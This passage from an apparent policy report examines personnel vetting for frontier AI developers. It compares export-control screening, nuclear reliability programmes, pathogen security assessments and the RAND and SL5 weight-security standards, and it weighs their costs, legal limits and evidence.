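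The idea of restricting foreign staff persists. Just Security cites a report in The Information that officials considered barring foreign staff from frontier models before the June executive order on AI, but dropped the idea after companies objected. After Alfozan's arrest, an advocacy group called Humans First warned that foreign nationals at AI companies could expose sensitive information, according to Mint's *AI national security threat*. Its chair, Amy Kremer, said that a spy can learn a great deal about a company's research and partners without stealing a model. Her point is reasonable, but it also applies to spies who are US citizens.

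### Screening by contacts and conduct

Companies that make aircraft, chips or weapons have dealt with deemed exports for decades without barring all foreign staff. The Export Administration Regulations, which cover civilian technology with military uses, treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign person as an export to that person's country. The Commerce Department normally goes by the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, so Anming Hu would have counted as Canadian.

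If the technology needs a licence for that country, the employer applies for one and keeps the employee away from the controlled work until the department decides. Each application covers one person and includes a CV. Some exceptions allow releases to nationals of partner countries, but Just Security says no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals.

A company writes a technology control plan, which sets out who may access which controlled technology and under what conditions. The Commerce Department looks for six elements in a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. A plan's restrictions can be narrow. For example, an engineer from a restricted country might work on most of a product but be barred from one laboratory and one server.

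These plans are meant to prevent breaches like one at Hu's university. In 2008 a jury convicted J. Reece Roth, a physics and engineering professor there, of export offences that included giving a Chinese and an Iranian student access to data from an Air Force drone project. Nowrasteh treats Roth as an exception, since most people in his data had no connection to national security. Roth was the insider who broke the rules, so checking the students' nationality would have helped only if somebody had also controlled what he could show them.

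An AI model can produce controlled information that nobody has stored in a file. For example, someone testing whether an unreleased model can help design a chemical weapon might receive controlled technical data in an answer, and a log of opened files would not show it. Just Security recommends that developers record what staff type into internal models and what the models output.

Section 126.18 of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the US rules for weapons and related technical data, sets out a more detailed test of individuals. It applies to foreign companies that are permitted to receive US defence technology and employ people of other nationalities. An employee's nationality does not by itself rule out access. The company can rely on a security clearance from its own government, or it can screen the employee for "substantive contacts" with a list of restricted countries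 that includes China. These contacts include regular travel to those countries, continuing contact with their agents or nationals, business relationships, a home or salary there, and other conduct that suggests the employee might pass technology on. An employee with such contacts is presumed to pose a risk of diversion and needs US approval for access.

The substantive-contacts test would pass an engineer who was born in Chengdu, moved to Canada with her whole family as a child and has not been back, whereas a rule based on birthplace would not. The test would flag an engineer born in Ohio who is paid by a company in Shenzhen for consulting, although his nationality would raise no concern. Read literally, it might also flag an engineer who phones her parents in Wuhan every Sunday, because she has continuing contact with Chinese nationals. Most people with family in China would have the same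 problem, so a screener who applied the test that way would in effect be vetting by nationality again.

So the follow-up matters at least as much as the test. An engineer's phone call to a parent should lead to a few questions, such as whether anyone has asked the parent about the engineer's work, and an undisclosed salary should lead to a proper investigation. Chen and Hu also had contacts with China, and the mistake in their cases was to treat those contacts and the missing disclosures as if they were already evidence of spying.

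Suppose two of the four harmful insiders at the company of 2,000 are dealing with a foreign state and the other two are acting alone. A contacts check finds the first two and also flags 5% of the 1,996 harmless employees, or about 100 people. Investigators then have 102 people to review, one in 51 of whom is harmful, and nobody has lost a job. The ban also left two insiders in place, but it did much more harm by excluding 600 people.

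This comparison assumes that the company can discover the contacts, but Ding, for example, concealed his from Google. The check also does not detect insiders who act alone, whom CPNI found to be the most common kind.

### Discrimination law and California's rules on reports

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits US employers from discriminating by national origin, which covers where a person or their ancestors came from. A company that refused to hire anyone born in China would almost certainly violate the act. There is an exception for jobs with a security requirement under a federal statute or executive order, but an employer's own concern about a country does not create such a requirement.

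The Immigration and Nationality Act separately bans discrimination by citizenship status. It protects citizens, refugees, people with asylum and most recent permanent residents, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires the employer to treat them differently. People on temporary work visas lack this protection, although Title VII still protects them from national-origin discrimination.

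Employers can break discrimination law while trying to obey export law. In April 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 to settle Justice Department claims that its export checks had discriminated against permanent residents, for example by demanding foreign passports from them. Export law lets permanent residents see controlled technology on the same terms as citizens, so it gave the company no reason to treat them differently. An employer may still ask everyone in a sensitive role the same questions about outside income or contact with foreign officials, but asking only employees with Chinese names would be harder to defend.

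California, where most frontier developers have their headquarters, also regulates background reports. Under its Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act, an employer that hires an outside firm to report on someone's character or background must tell that person the nature and scope of the inquiry in writing, get their written permission and let them request a copy of the report. This protection is sensible for an ordinary job, since reports contain mistakes that often only the subject can spot.

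Showing candidates their assessments creates a problem for counterintelligence, because a real agent would learn what investigators knew and perhaps how they knew it. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organisation that works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that companies could not show a candidate an assessment of that candidate's links to foreign intelligence. Just Security suggests that Congress could override the state's procedures only for a small, defined set of AI roles. But this would remove a way of correcting errors for the people whose careers depend most on the result, and Hu's case shows that even the FBI can rely on false information.

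### The offer of government help with vetting

A week before the letter to Anthropic, President Donald Trump signed a memorandum that allowed for vetting individuals instead. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, directs the Pentagon, the Energy Department and intelligence officials to form partnerships with willing companies to protect the most advanced AI technology. The partnerships were to be formed within 120 days, by 3 October 2026, and "may include" sharing intelligence about threats, joint security exercises and "assisting with personnel vetting". The memorandum does not oblige any agency to vet anyone, or any company to accept the help.

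Government agencies know things that no employer could legally find out. For example, the only evidence that an applicant's business partner is a foreign intelligence officer may be an intercepted message. Just Security proposes that the government keep such information and give the company only a recommendation about access, which could avoid some of the conflict with California's rules. It could also make vetting depend less on nationality, because an agency with specific evidence about one engineer has less need to suspect the other 599 of the same nationality.

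However, a recommendation without reasons is hard to judge. The company would not know whether "do not grant access" was based on an intercepted message or on a cousin in the Chinese army, and the engineer would have no chance to explain the relationship. Oppenheimer faced a similar difficulty at his 1954 hearing. The company could limit the damage by using a bad recommendation only to keep the engineer away from the weights, not to dismiss the engineer. It could also ask for a second government reviewer who is allowed to see the evidence.

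## Reliability programmes for nuclear weapons and dangerous pathogens

The United States has two programmes that certify individuals for nuclear work and then keep reviewing them. The Defense Department's Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) covers people who have or control access to nuclear weapons. The Energy Department's Human Reliability Program (HRP) covers people who can enter certain nuclear facilities or handle certain materials unescorted. Both consider whether someone is currently fit for the work, so a bereavement or a drinking problem can matter as much as a foreign bank account. Laboratories that study dangerous pathogens have a less demanding system, which Congress tightened after the anthrax letter attacks of 2001.

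### Certification and yearly review

The Department of Energy created the Human Reliability Program (HRP) in 2004 by merging two older programmes. Candidates must already hold the department's Q clearance. The regulation in the electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) also requires a supervisor's review, a medical assessment, a management evaluation and a security review every year. Staff take random drug and alcohol tests at least once every 12 months. The department's *What Is the HRP?* also lists a psychological test every third year and, for some posts, a counterintelligence evaluation.

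Each reviewer is likely to notice different things. If an engineer starts drinking after a divorce, her supervisor may see missed deadlines, the site doctor may learn that she isn't sleeping, and the security office may hear about an arrest for drunk driving. Each might look minor alone, but the official who certifies her can consider them together, which Jack Teixeira's unit could not do.

The PRP dates from the early 1960s. GAO's *Nuclear Personnel Reliability Program* (1992) describes how a certifying official considers a candidate's security investigation and medical history, interviews the candidate and decides whether to certify them. Supervisors and medical staff are then supposed to keep watching certified people for changes. The programme also encourages people to step aside temporarily if stress or illness might affect their judgement.

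According to ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025), a certifying official might suspend someone who seems suicidal until a mental health assessment is complete. A suspension lasts up to three months, and officials can extend it three months at a time for up to a year. Permanent removal, or decertification, needs approval from a more senior official, and the person must get written reasons within 15 days. The Energy Department offers hearings, and its *Human Reliability Program* (2018) clarified the procedures and the burden of proof.

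### What the removal figures show

In 1990 the PRP covered about 66,500 people. GAO reported that fewer than 4% a year had permanently lost their certification in the preceding years, or fewer than about 2,700 people at the programme's 1990 size. The reasons included substance abuse, negligence, conviction for a serious offence and poor physical or mental health. Neither the Defense Department nor the Energy Department appears to publish current removal rates. The nearest substitute is the number of clearance appeals handled by the Energy Department's appeals office. ClearanceJobs reported 96 in fiscal 2017, including some HRP cases, mainly over trustworthiness or criminal conduct, mental conditions, alcohol and drugs. The number of people removed cannot be worked out from the number of appeals.

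Figures from the Personnel Reliability Program suggest that a check at hiring goes out of date. If 3% of certified people lose their certification each year, about 26% of any starting group will have lost it after ten years. But some of those removals may correct lenient decisions at the start. GAO examined 54 personnel records at one site and found 6 people who had used drugs before joining, with no explanation in the files of why officials had accepted them.

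Removal statistics do not measure how many saboteurs a programme stops. Suppose the 66,500 people included 20 potential saboteurs, and officials removed 3% of everyone, about 2,000 people, in a year. If saboteurs were as likely as anyone else to lose their certification, the removals would include 0.6 of them on average. If they were ten times as likely, the removals would include 6. The annual statistics would look almost the same in both cases, because officials record a drink problem, an illness or a conviction and never learn what the person would have done with continued access.

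### Two-person control

Nuclear security programmes also plan for the possibility that certification will sometimes fail. They use two-person control, under which nobody can carry out a sensitive action alone. The US armed forces developed the rule for nuclear weapons early in the Cold War and originally called it the two-man rule. Both people must be authorised, be able to see what the other is doing, and understand the task well enough to recognise a wrong step. In Minuteman missile launch centres, two officers have to turn their keys at the same time, and the locks are too far apart for one person to reach both.

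The rule can help a lot even when screening is poor. In the earlier example of a company with 2,000 staff, any of the 4 harmful insiders could steal the weights alone. If copying the weights required two people and the company paired them at random, a harmful insider's partner would also be harmful only about once in 670 pairings. But this assumes that partners pay attention, and that insiders can't choose their partners or talk a colleague into helping.

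Criminals can also force both people in a two-person rule to cooperate. Bunn and Sagan (2014), in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, describe the 2004 robbery of the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland. Two managers had to work together to open the vault, so the thieves took the managers' families hostage. They stole £26 million. Prosecutors later charged one manager as a willing participant, but a court acquitted him.

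Insiders also choose to act together. Groups of insiders committed roughly 10% of the crimes in one database that Bunn and Sagan cite. In 1998, a group at a large Russian nuclear weapons facility tried to steal 18.5 kg of highly enriched uranium, potentially enough for a bomb. Yet in a survey of nuclear security experts, most called a single insider a highly credible threat, while none said the same of several insiders working together.

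Biologists have been less willing to adopt the two-person rule. Imperiale's *Public Consultation on Personnel Reliability* reported a general lack of support for it at a 2009 meeting. A partner may also be less useful in a laboratory than in a missile silo, since a colleague could easily miss the theft of a tiny sample, which is enough to grow a large quantity of a pathogen.

### The security risk assessment for pathogens

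US law restricts access to "select agents", which are pathogens and toxins that could seriously threaten people, animals or plants. Anyone who needs unescorted access must pass a security risk assessment. *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009), a report by the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, describes the assessment as it worked then. Applicants gave fingerprints and answered questions on an FBI form about crime, illegal drugs, mental health and military discharge. Officials then searched federal databases for criminal records, terrorist ties and immigration problems.

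The decision depended mainly on legal bars, such as a conviction for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, unlawful drug use, commitment to a mental institution or a dishonourable discharge. Another bar applied to nationals of countries that the US government listed as state sponsors of terrorism, unless they were permanent residents. In 2009 the list had only four countries (Cuba, Iran, Sudan and Syria), so this rule excluded far fewer people than a ban on foreign staff would have.

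Approval lasted five years, but the FBI learned automatically if an approved person was arrested, and had begun checking names against databases about every six months. Fewer than 1% of applicants were in a barred category. NSABB took this as a sign that institutions were already turning away unsuitable people or that the assessment deterred them. It may also mean that few scientists have a felony conviction or a dishonourable discharge. None of these explanations shows that the assessment found people who would misuse a pathogen.

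### Bruce Ivins

Ivins joined the Army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, in 1980 and became a senior anthrax researcher. The FBI concluded that he alone prepared and posted the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people and sickened 17 others. He died in 2008 of an apparently deliberate overdose after learning that prosecutors planned to indict him, so the case never went to trial. With a court's permission, the Justice Department then obtained his sealed psychiatric records, and a panel of nine experts studied them.

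CBS News' *Panel* reports an expert panel's finding that, about a year before the laboratory hired him, Ivins showed a psychiatrist a dangerous side that his colleagues did not see. He later left his psychiatric history off medical forms. Although he named the psychiatrist on disclosure forms, background investigators never interviewed her or read her records. The panel concluded that he would have lost his clearance, and so his access to anthrax, if officials had known about this history.

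Later checks were little better. The Army granted Ivins a clearance in September 2004, according to CBS News, and did not require periodic reinvestigations until 2009. New rules in 2005 required laboratory staff to be mentally and emotionally stable, but a former official who had helped introduce them told 6abc that Ivins was responsible for reporting his own problems. He lost access to the anthrax strain used in the letters only in November 2007, after the FBI raided his home. In July 2008 his therapist testified that he had tried to murder several people, an allegation that no criminal court tested.

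None of the legal bars in the security risk assessment would obviously have excluded him for most of his career. He was a US citizen with no known felony conviction, and outpatient treatment does not count as commitment to an institution. Medical staff did hospitalise him against his will in July 2008, and the panel believed this had prevented a mass shooting, according to Lawfare.

The panel also judged that Ivins had the disposition, motive and means to send the letters. The Bend Bulletin's *Psychiatrists agree* reports that the panel thought he wanted revenge on imagined enemies, including the news media, along with personal importance and a future for his anthrax research. Bunn and Sagan think he probably wanted to renew interest in the threat of anthrax and may not have meant to hurt anyone. Experts disagreed about his motive even with years of investigation and extensive medical records.

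There are reasons for caution about the panel. Its chairman, Gregory Saathoff, had consulted for the FBI during the investigation, and the bureau paid the panel's expenses. Some of Ivins's colleagues still defended him. A 2011 blog post by emptywheel, *New Standard for Justice*, mocked the panel for giving weight to question marks Ivins had written beside questions on a 1987 form.

The scientific evidence was also weaker than the FBI had claimed. After a National Research Council committee spent 18 months reviewing it, the committee's chair said the evidence was consistent with the FBI's conclusions "but not as definitive as stated" (Associated Press, 2011). The spores in the letters were consistent with spores in a flask that Ivins kept, but could have come from elsewhere. PBS's *Secret Reports* calls the case largely circumstantial and says the FBI had to rule out as many as 419 other people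 who could have obtained spores from the flask. The FBI replied that it had also relied on ordinary detective work.

If Ivins was innocent, his vetting was still flawed, but fixing it would not have prevented the attacks. If he was guilty, his psychiatric history would still make a poor general test. Suppose 10% of the other 419 people also had a history serious enough to worry an employer. Excluding everyone with such a history would have removed about 42 harmless people along with Ivins. The panel did not try to profile a bioterrorist, and Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012) says none of the panel's members believed that such a profile exists.

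### Why the biosecurity board rejected a national programme

The government asked NSABB whether everyone with access to select agents should go through a reliability programme like the nuclear ones. In May 2009 the board advised against it. The board could not consider the details of Ivins's vetting, because nobody had briefed it on them and the behavioural panel did not publish its findings until 2011.

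NSABB agreed that it wanted scientists who were, among other things, emotionally stable and not vulnerable to coercion. It could not find objective ways to measure some of these qualities, or good evidence that people who lacked them were more likely to misuse a pathogen. After long debate, its members accepted that psychological tests often detect major mental illness, but thought them less reliable for subtler problems and said that identifying malevolent intent was "if not impossible, at least extremely difficult". Research on integrity tests does not contradict this assessment.

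NSABB was just as doubtful about credit checks. Graduate students, technicians and tenured professors all work with select agents, and their finances differ so much that the board called the checks "essentially meaningless" as a measure of vulnerability. Full security clearances would cover more, but they were expensive, took months and would discourage academics. The board worried that talented young researchers would choose other fields or that the work would move to countries with weaker rules. It judged these losses could do more harm to public health and national security than insiders would.

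The board preferred engaged leadership, meaning supervisors who know their staff, take security seriously and make it easy to report a concern. Many of the people it consulted considered this the best defence. But the board cited no measurements of how many insiders good leadership stops, so the evidence for this recommendation was no stronger than the evidence for the tests. The recommendation was easier to justify because engaged leadership cost less than testing and excluded nobody.

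The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) observed that people in several major espionage and terrorism cases had already passed screening, and it devoted half of its personnel chapter to managing staff after hiring. Culp (2013) singles out random drug tests and inquiries into sudden unexplained wealth as exceptions to the two bodies' doubts about such methods.

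The government eventually chose something in between. Under an executive order of 2010 and rules issued in 2012, it put the most dangerous select agents, including anthrax, in a top tier. NSABB had also recommended dividing or shortening the list, because the same strict controls applied to agents that differed widely in danger. Institutions that hold top-tier agents must assess each person's suitability before granting access and keep assessing it afterwards. They must also have procedures for people to report their own problems and those of colleagues, but they decide much of the method themselves.

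### Warnings that organisations ignored

Bunn and Sagan draw ten lessons from insider cases in nuclear facilities, armies, banks and other organisations. One is that a background check is not enough to establish that an employee is safe. In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, a trusted, long-serving employee at a Russian plant, stole 1.5 kg of weapons-usable uranium from it. Bunn and Sagan also point out that an honest employee who passes a check may later be coerced by a threat to their family.

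Organisations also often fail to act on obvious warnings. Nidal Hasan, an Army psychiatrist, spent years telling colleagues and supervisors that he approved of suicide bombers, and then killed 13 people at Fort Hood, Texas, in 2009. Removing an officer was slow and troublesome, the Army was short of psychiatrists, and some officers feared that disciplining a Muslim for his opinions would look like discrimination. Hasan was also about to transfer, so his superiors could leave him for another base to deal with. All his formal evaluations were positive. When a counterterrorism team looked into his emails to a foreign extremist, it relied on those evaluations and did not interview anyone who knew him.

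Screening at US nuclear power plants missed something similar. Sharif Mobley worked at five of them between 2002 and 2008. He had unescorted access, though not to the most vital areas. He called non-Muslim colleagues "infidels" and warned members of his union to "look out" if a holy war came. The rules required co-workers to report suspicious behaviour, but apparently none did. Yemeni authorities arrested him in 2010 for alleged involvement with al-Qaeda. There is no indication that he harmed any of the plants.

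The PRP had the same weakness. A Pentagon official told GAO that supervisors rarely learned of a problem from colleagues. In one Navy case, a man talked about suicide, his colleagues assumed he was joking, and he killed himself on guard duty. In another, colleagues knew that a man drank heavily, carried an unauthorised handgun and said he would have no problem killing anyone. Nobody told PRP supervisors, and he killed three people and then himself. The Defense Department responded by drafting a duty to report, under which silence could count against a person's own reliability.

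A study of computer sabotage by insiders, also cited by Bunn and Sagan, found that 97% of the saboteurs had worried a supervisor or colleague beforehand. This is good evidence that organisations miss chances to intervene, but a study of known attacks could not show how many harmless employees also worry their colleagues. Bunn and Sagan also deliberately chose failures, so their cases show how protection fails but not how often it works. Still, Hasan's superiors could have acted on his conduct and poor performance without predicting a massacre.

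### When disclosure costs someone their work

Reliability programmes rely on staff to disclose many of their own illnesses and debts, which is a reason to be lenient. Staff are less likely to disclose a problem if they expect to lose their certification for good than if they expect a few weeks away from sensitive work. Suppose, hypothetically, that 100 certified staff become depressed in a year, and that 60 would tell a supervisor under the lenient rule but only 15 under the strict one. The strict rule would then leave 85 people working with a problem their supervisor doesn't know about, compared with 40. A hidden illness or debt also gives a blackmailer something to use.

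The panel on Ivins recommended making the release of medical records a condition of a clearance, according to The Washington Times (2011). The records would have revealed what he left off his forms. But Ivins had a psychiatric record because he sought treatment, and staff who know that their employer will read their records may avoid seeing a psychiatrist. An employer could instead ask a doctor to judge whether someone is fit for the work and keep the details confidential, although that gives the doctor a great deal of discretion.

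What happens to someone who steps aside also matters. The PRP officially does not treat removal as punishment, but a technician who loses certification may also lose an assignment their career depends on. Culp describes proposals for laboratories to let troubled researchers give up access temporarily, without punishment or stigma. To make such an arrangement credible, an employer would need to offer other work at the same pay and a clear way to return. Even then, some people will conceal a problem or fail to recognise it, so supervisors and colleagues still have to be willing to report what they see.

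## Vetting graded by access: the SL5 Standard and the practice of AI developers

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) recommended that AI developers expecting attacks from capable states run a programme comparable to the Personnel Reliability Program for everyone with direct access to the weights. The same report introduced the five Security Levels, and a non-profit group has since drafted a standard for the highest one. Both documents grade checks by access, so an engineer who can copy the weights gets much closer scrutiny than a colleague who answers customers' emails.

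### What RAND asks at each level

RAND defines each level by the attackers a developer should be able to stop. Each level also includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers to stop | Main measures on staff and access |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Security training for new staff, access to weights only for relevant groups, a log of who used them |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Regular training, fake phishing emails to test staff, weights kept on servers and off laptops |
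| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Background checks for all staff, screening every six months for people with sensitive access, limits on their number |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | A reliability programme for people with direct access, occasional integrity tests |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | Supervised physical access for everyone, personal protection for executives and people who handle sensitive material |

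SL2 does not cover insider threats, although RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. SL2 allows the whole relevant development team to have access and requires no background checks. A developer that claims to meet SL2 has therefore promised very little about its staff.

At SL3 the developer also trains employees to report suspicious behaviour and tells them that it monitors their use of the weights, partly as a deterrent. RAND cites a Defense Department finding that people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40% of cases involving convicted employees who had taken data. That is far below the 97% in the study of computer sabotage that Bunn and Sagan cite. A thief may have more reason than an angry saboteur to behave normally.

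The strongest SL3 measures protect the weights by limiting what staff can do with them, which doesn't require the developer to judge anyone's character. Up to 100 people may run their own code on the weights through a system that restricts how much data comes out. Up to 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and only 20 may make copies. For the restricted system, RAND suggests a quota of 1 gigabyte of output a month for each approved researcher. At that rate, one researcher would need about 83 years to take a one-terabyte model. RAND advises developers to assume that the useful part of a model is at least ten times smaller than the file, since a compressed copy can still perform well. Even a tenth of the file would take about eight years.

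Grading by access also makes frequent screening practical. If nobody falls into more than one of the three groups, 170 people need screening twice a year. At 20 hours per review, the figure assumed earlier for a closer look, the screening would take 6,800 hours a year, or three to four full-time investigators. Screening everyone at a company of 2,000 just as often would take about 40 investigators.

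At SL4, everyone with access to the internal network or code comes under an insider threat programme like those the US government requires for classified information. The stricter reliability programme, for people with direct access to the weights, includes some monitoring and, if possible, help from counterintelligence agencies. RAND recommends integrity tests because some forms appear to deter misconduct, though it says it is unclear how well they predict it. It also wants developers to vet investors, who could use their influence to weaken security.

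RAND's evidence for this is mainly expert opinion. Its team interviewed 32 people, only two of whom specialized in insider threats. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about the higher levels, especially about measures that would reduce productivity or damage a company's culture. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens. Others thought this was unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

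At Nevo's illustrative 2% risk per person, the chance that at least one of 20 people acting independently would steal the weights is 33%. Among 100 people, it is 87%. If every copy needs a second person from the same group, a theft requires two willing people, and the chance that the 20 include at least two is about 6%.

### The five tiers of the SL5 draft

The SL5 Task Force, founded in March 2025, wants developers to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Its draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), concentrates on measures that take years to prepare. It is meant to defend against attackers comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion and the help of a state. Such an attacker could easily afford to train a job applicant or cultivate an employee.

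The draft gives every position a Sensitivity Level, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for custody of the weights. The developer reviews these levels every year, and sooner if someone's duties change significantly. Everyone fills in a "Private SF-86", a disclosure form modelled on the US clearance questionnaire, which the developer checks against sources a private employer may lawfully use.

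| Tier | Checks | What the employee agrees to |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Private SF-86 and baseline checks, repeated every 18 months at SenL-1 | Confidentiality and monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Private SF-86 and deeper checks | Also reporting foreign contacts and limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Also interviews with the employee and referees | Also notice of travel and two-person approval for critical operations |
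| SenL-5 | As for SenL-4, repeated every 13 months | Also special rules for custodians and restrictions after leaving |

Monitoring also increases with access. At the two lowest tiers, the company periodically checks criminal records and audits accounts, while at SenL-5 it closely watches what people do on the most restricted systems. If it sees warning signs, it may suspend someone's access and screen them again early.

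The fixed intervals are surprisingly long. RAND asks for screening every six months at SL3, two levels lower, whereas the SL5 draft sets a 13-month interval even for custodians. If an employee became a threat at a random moment, the next scheduled screening would be an average of six and a half months away at SenL-5 and nine months away at SenL-1. According to prosecutors, Linwei Ding's uploads at Google spanned just over 11 months, so they could all have fallen between two screenings on a 13-month cycle. The draft therefore depends on monitoring to detect changes between screenings.

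Asking for a Private SF-86 at every tier is also hard to justify. A receptionist with no access to models or secure rooms would have to disclose as much about their background as a custodian. The completed forms would be worth stealing too, because a recruiter could use them to find employees with debts or vulnerable relatives. A developer could reduce this risk by asking the lower tiers for less and deleting answers it no longer needs.

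### Ruth and Daniel

Suppose Ruth tests how well an unreleased model translates legal documents by typing questions and reading its answers. Daniel maintains the storage for the weights and can move them between data centres. The company puts Ruth at SenL-3 and Daniel at SenL-5.

Ruth's form lists a brother who runs a business in Seoul and a small student loan. Neither is alarming, and she agrees to report new foreign contacts and to ask before taking a second job. Her software shows her only the model's text output, so she can't copy the weights. But she could collect thousands of answers to help a competitor train an imitation. This is one reason Thiergart and colleagues count a model's outputs among the assets to protect. An unreleased model may also have fewer restrictions than the public version.

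The most useful evidence about Ruth is therefore the log of inputs and outputs that Just Security recommends; a second copy of her disclosure form would add little. If a legal translator starts asking detailed questions about toxic chemicals, a reviewer has a specific reason to talk to her. She may be helping a colleague with a safety test, which the reviewer can check with the colleague.

Daniel's vetting is more thorough. Investigators interview him and the people he names as referees, and he accepts restrictions that continue after he leaves. Suppose he passes honestly, and two months later a stranger who claims to represent a research charity befriends him. His next scheduled screening is 11 months away. If he then tries to copy the weights, the main obstacle is that he needs another authorised person's approval. Thiergart and colleagues say that this two-person approval is particularly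 important because private vetting has limits against sophisticated adversaries. The draft also sets a physical limit on how much data can leave the isolated systems holding the weights, and larger transfers must use encrypted physical media.

The draft also requires any computer with network access to protected information to be inside a secure area called a Red Zone, which only SenL-5 staff may enter without an escort. Read literally, this rule covers an internal system for querying protected models, so Ruth would need either SenL-5 clearance or a SenL-5 colleague beside her whenever she worked. If 300 researchers are in her position, the company must either give them all its highest clearance or use a great deal of staff time on escorts. Clearing so many people at the top level would undermine the purpose of graded vetting, although the company could still keep Ruth from accessing the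 weights themselves.

### Knowledge that leaves with the employee

Output limits don't stop employees from taking out what they remember. RAND restricted its 2024 report to weights partly because a model's architecture, the structure the trained numbers fit into, is much smaller than the weights. It can leave "in the mind of an engineer", and many more people need to know it.

The SL5 draft protects research that would help an adversary develop comparable models, but it assigns the tiers according to access to protected models and critical infrastructure. A scientist who knows the company's best training methods but never accesses the weights could be placed in a lower tier than an engineer who maintains a storage system and doesn't know those methods. Restrictions on employees after they leave first appear at SenL-5, so they might not apply to the scientist.

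A developer could fix this by also grading positions according to what people know. It could divide research so that fewer people see all of it, as Leslie Groves did on the Manhattan Project, though Leo Szilard blamed that policy for a serious delay. Vetting matters more for knowledge of methods than for weights, because no technical barrier stops an engineer from describing a method over dinner. It is also least reliable here, since such a conversation leaves no log.

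### Private or government vetting

Thiergart and colleagues describe their tiers as the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearances, but leave open whether that is enough for SL5. A company can check references, court records and credit reports where the law allows, but it can't search intelligence files. Lying to an employer also doesn't carry the same federal criminal liability as lying on the government's SF-86. If a foreign service has prepared an applicant with a clean record and friendly referees, the company may find nothing that contradicts the applicant's story.

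The draft suggests three ways for the government to help: classified contracts, arrangements for sharing information and new legal powers. A classified contract could let an agency sponsor some of a company's staff for clearances. Information sharing would be narrower: an agency might warn a company about a particular person, as the June 2026 presidential memorandum on AI security could allow. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach SL5 that would include work on personnel security.

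Government vetting would have its own difficulties. Ordinary US clearances are for citizens, but a large share of the leading AI researchers in the country come from abroad. The draft lists equivalent screening for non-citizens and overseas offices as an unsolved problem. A clearance also would not guarantee that its holder could be trusted, since Ana Montes and Aldrich Ames both spied while holding one.

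For most developers, private vetting is probably adequate against ordinary thieves and applicants with false degrees. It seems much less adequate against the attackers described in the SL5 draft, and government help would only partly fix that. The better investment is often to limit the harm from the remaining vetting mistakes, for example by cutting the number of custodians from 100 to 20.

This judgement is based more on reasoning than on measurement. In *How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk*, Martin and Mercer describe personnel security as an immature and somewhat neglected discipline, and they think many of its methods are supported by limited evidence. A developer that adopted the five tiers could improve the evidence by recording how many problems each check uncovered and which of them another check would have found anyway.

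### Published plans and verified practice

Anthropic and OpenAI have been in contact with the people developing the SL5 draft. Its acknowledgements list Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security; Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's security chief; and Vijay Bolina, formerly Google DeepMind's security chief. According to the draft, the people it thanks do not necessarily endorse all of its contents. The acknowledgements are evidence that people with relevant experience contributed, but not that any of the three companies uses the tiers.

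The companies' public statements about their staff are also hard to check. For example, when OpenAI described its access controls to Reuters, it did not say how many people can copy the weights or how often anyone reviews them. An outsider would need those figures to compare the company with RAND's levels.

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a blog post, gives an outside estimate that frontier developers are at roughly SL3. It also reports that in April 2026 an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through access given to a contractor. Using a model is much less serious than taking its weights, but the reported incident shows how careful vetting of employees can miss people who get in through another company. The SL5 draft would assign Sensitivity Levels to outside developers too, and would require vendors to have an escort in a Red Zone.

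There is also some evidence of weaker practice. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though this was likely to become less common. RAND rules that out at SL2. If the speaker was right, at least some developers had not met a requirement that comes before any of RAND's measures against insiders. A company in that position could run excellent background checks and still lose its weights through a stolen laptop.

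Certification would not automatically solve the problem. RAND says its levels are rough guidance, not a compliance regime. Under the SL5 draft, a company's chief security officer or site security manager could approve the company's own secure facilities, and Thiergart and colleagues ask whether this would give meaningful assurance. An independent tester can provide better evidence. At SL3, RAND wants a skilled outside team to receive employee credentials and try to reach the weights, which tests what an insider could do. A company could also publish how many people have each kind of access and what share are overdue for screening, without naming anyone or describing its defences.

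### Beliefs about AI risk

Many employees of AI companies worry about the technology they build. In July 2026, more than 1,100 of them signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement on the speed of AI development. A security team might be tempted to treat such views as a sign of risk, since Nevo warned that a recruiter could present a leak as a way to slow AI down.

But a recruiter can appeal just as easily to people who want more openness, so someone's opinion mainly helps predict which appeal the recruiter would use. Known leaks also give no reason to single out people who want to slow down. Mistral described the source of its 2024 leak as "over-enthusiastic", and nobody knows what motivated the person who leaked LLaMA.

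If one employee in 500 is a harmful insider, as in the earlier example, and signatories are no more likely than others to be harmful, about 2 of the 1,100 signatories would be harmful. If signatories were three times as likely as others to be harmful, the number would be about 7, and investigators would still have to examine more than 160 people for each harmful one. At 20 hours each, reviewing all the signatories would take 22,000 hours. A spy who wanted to avoid attention would also be unlikely to sign a public statement.

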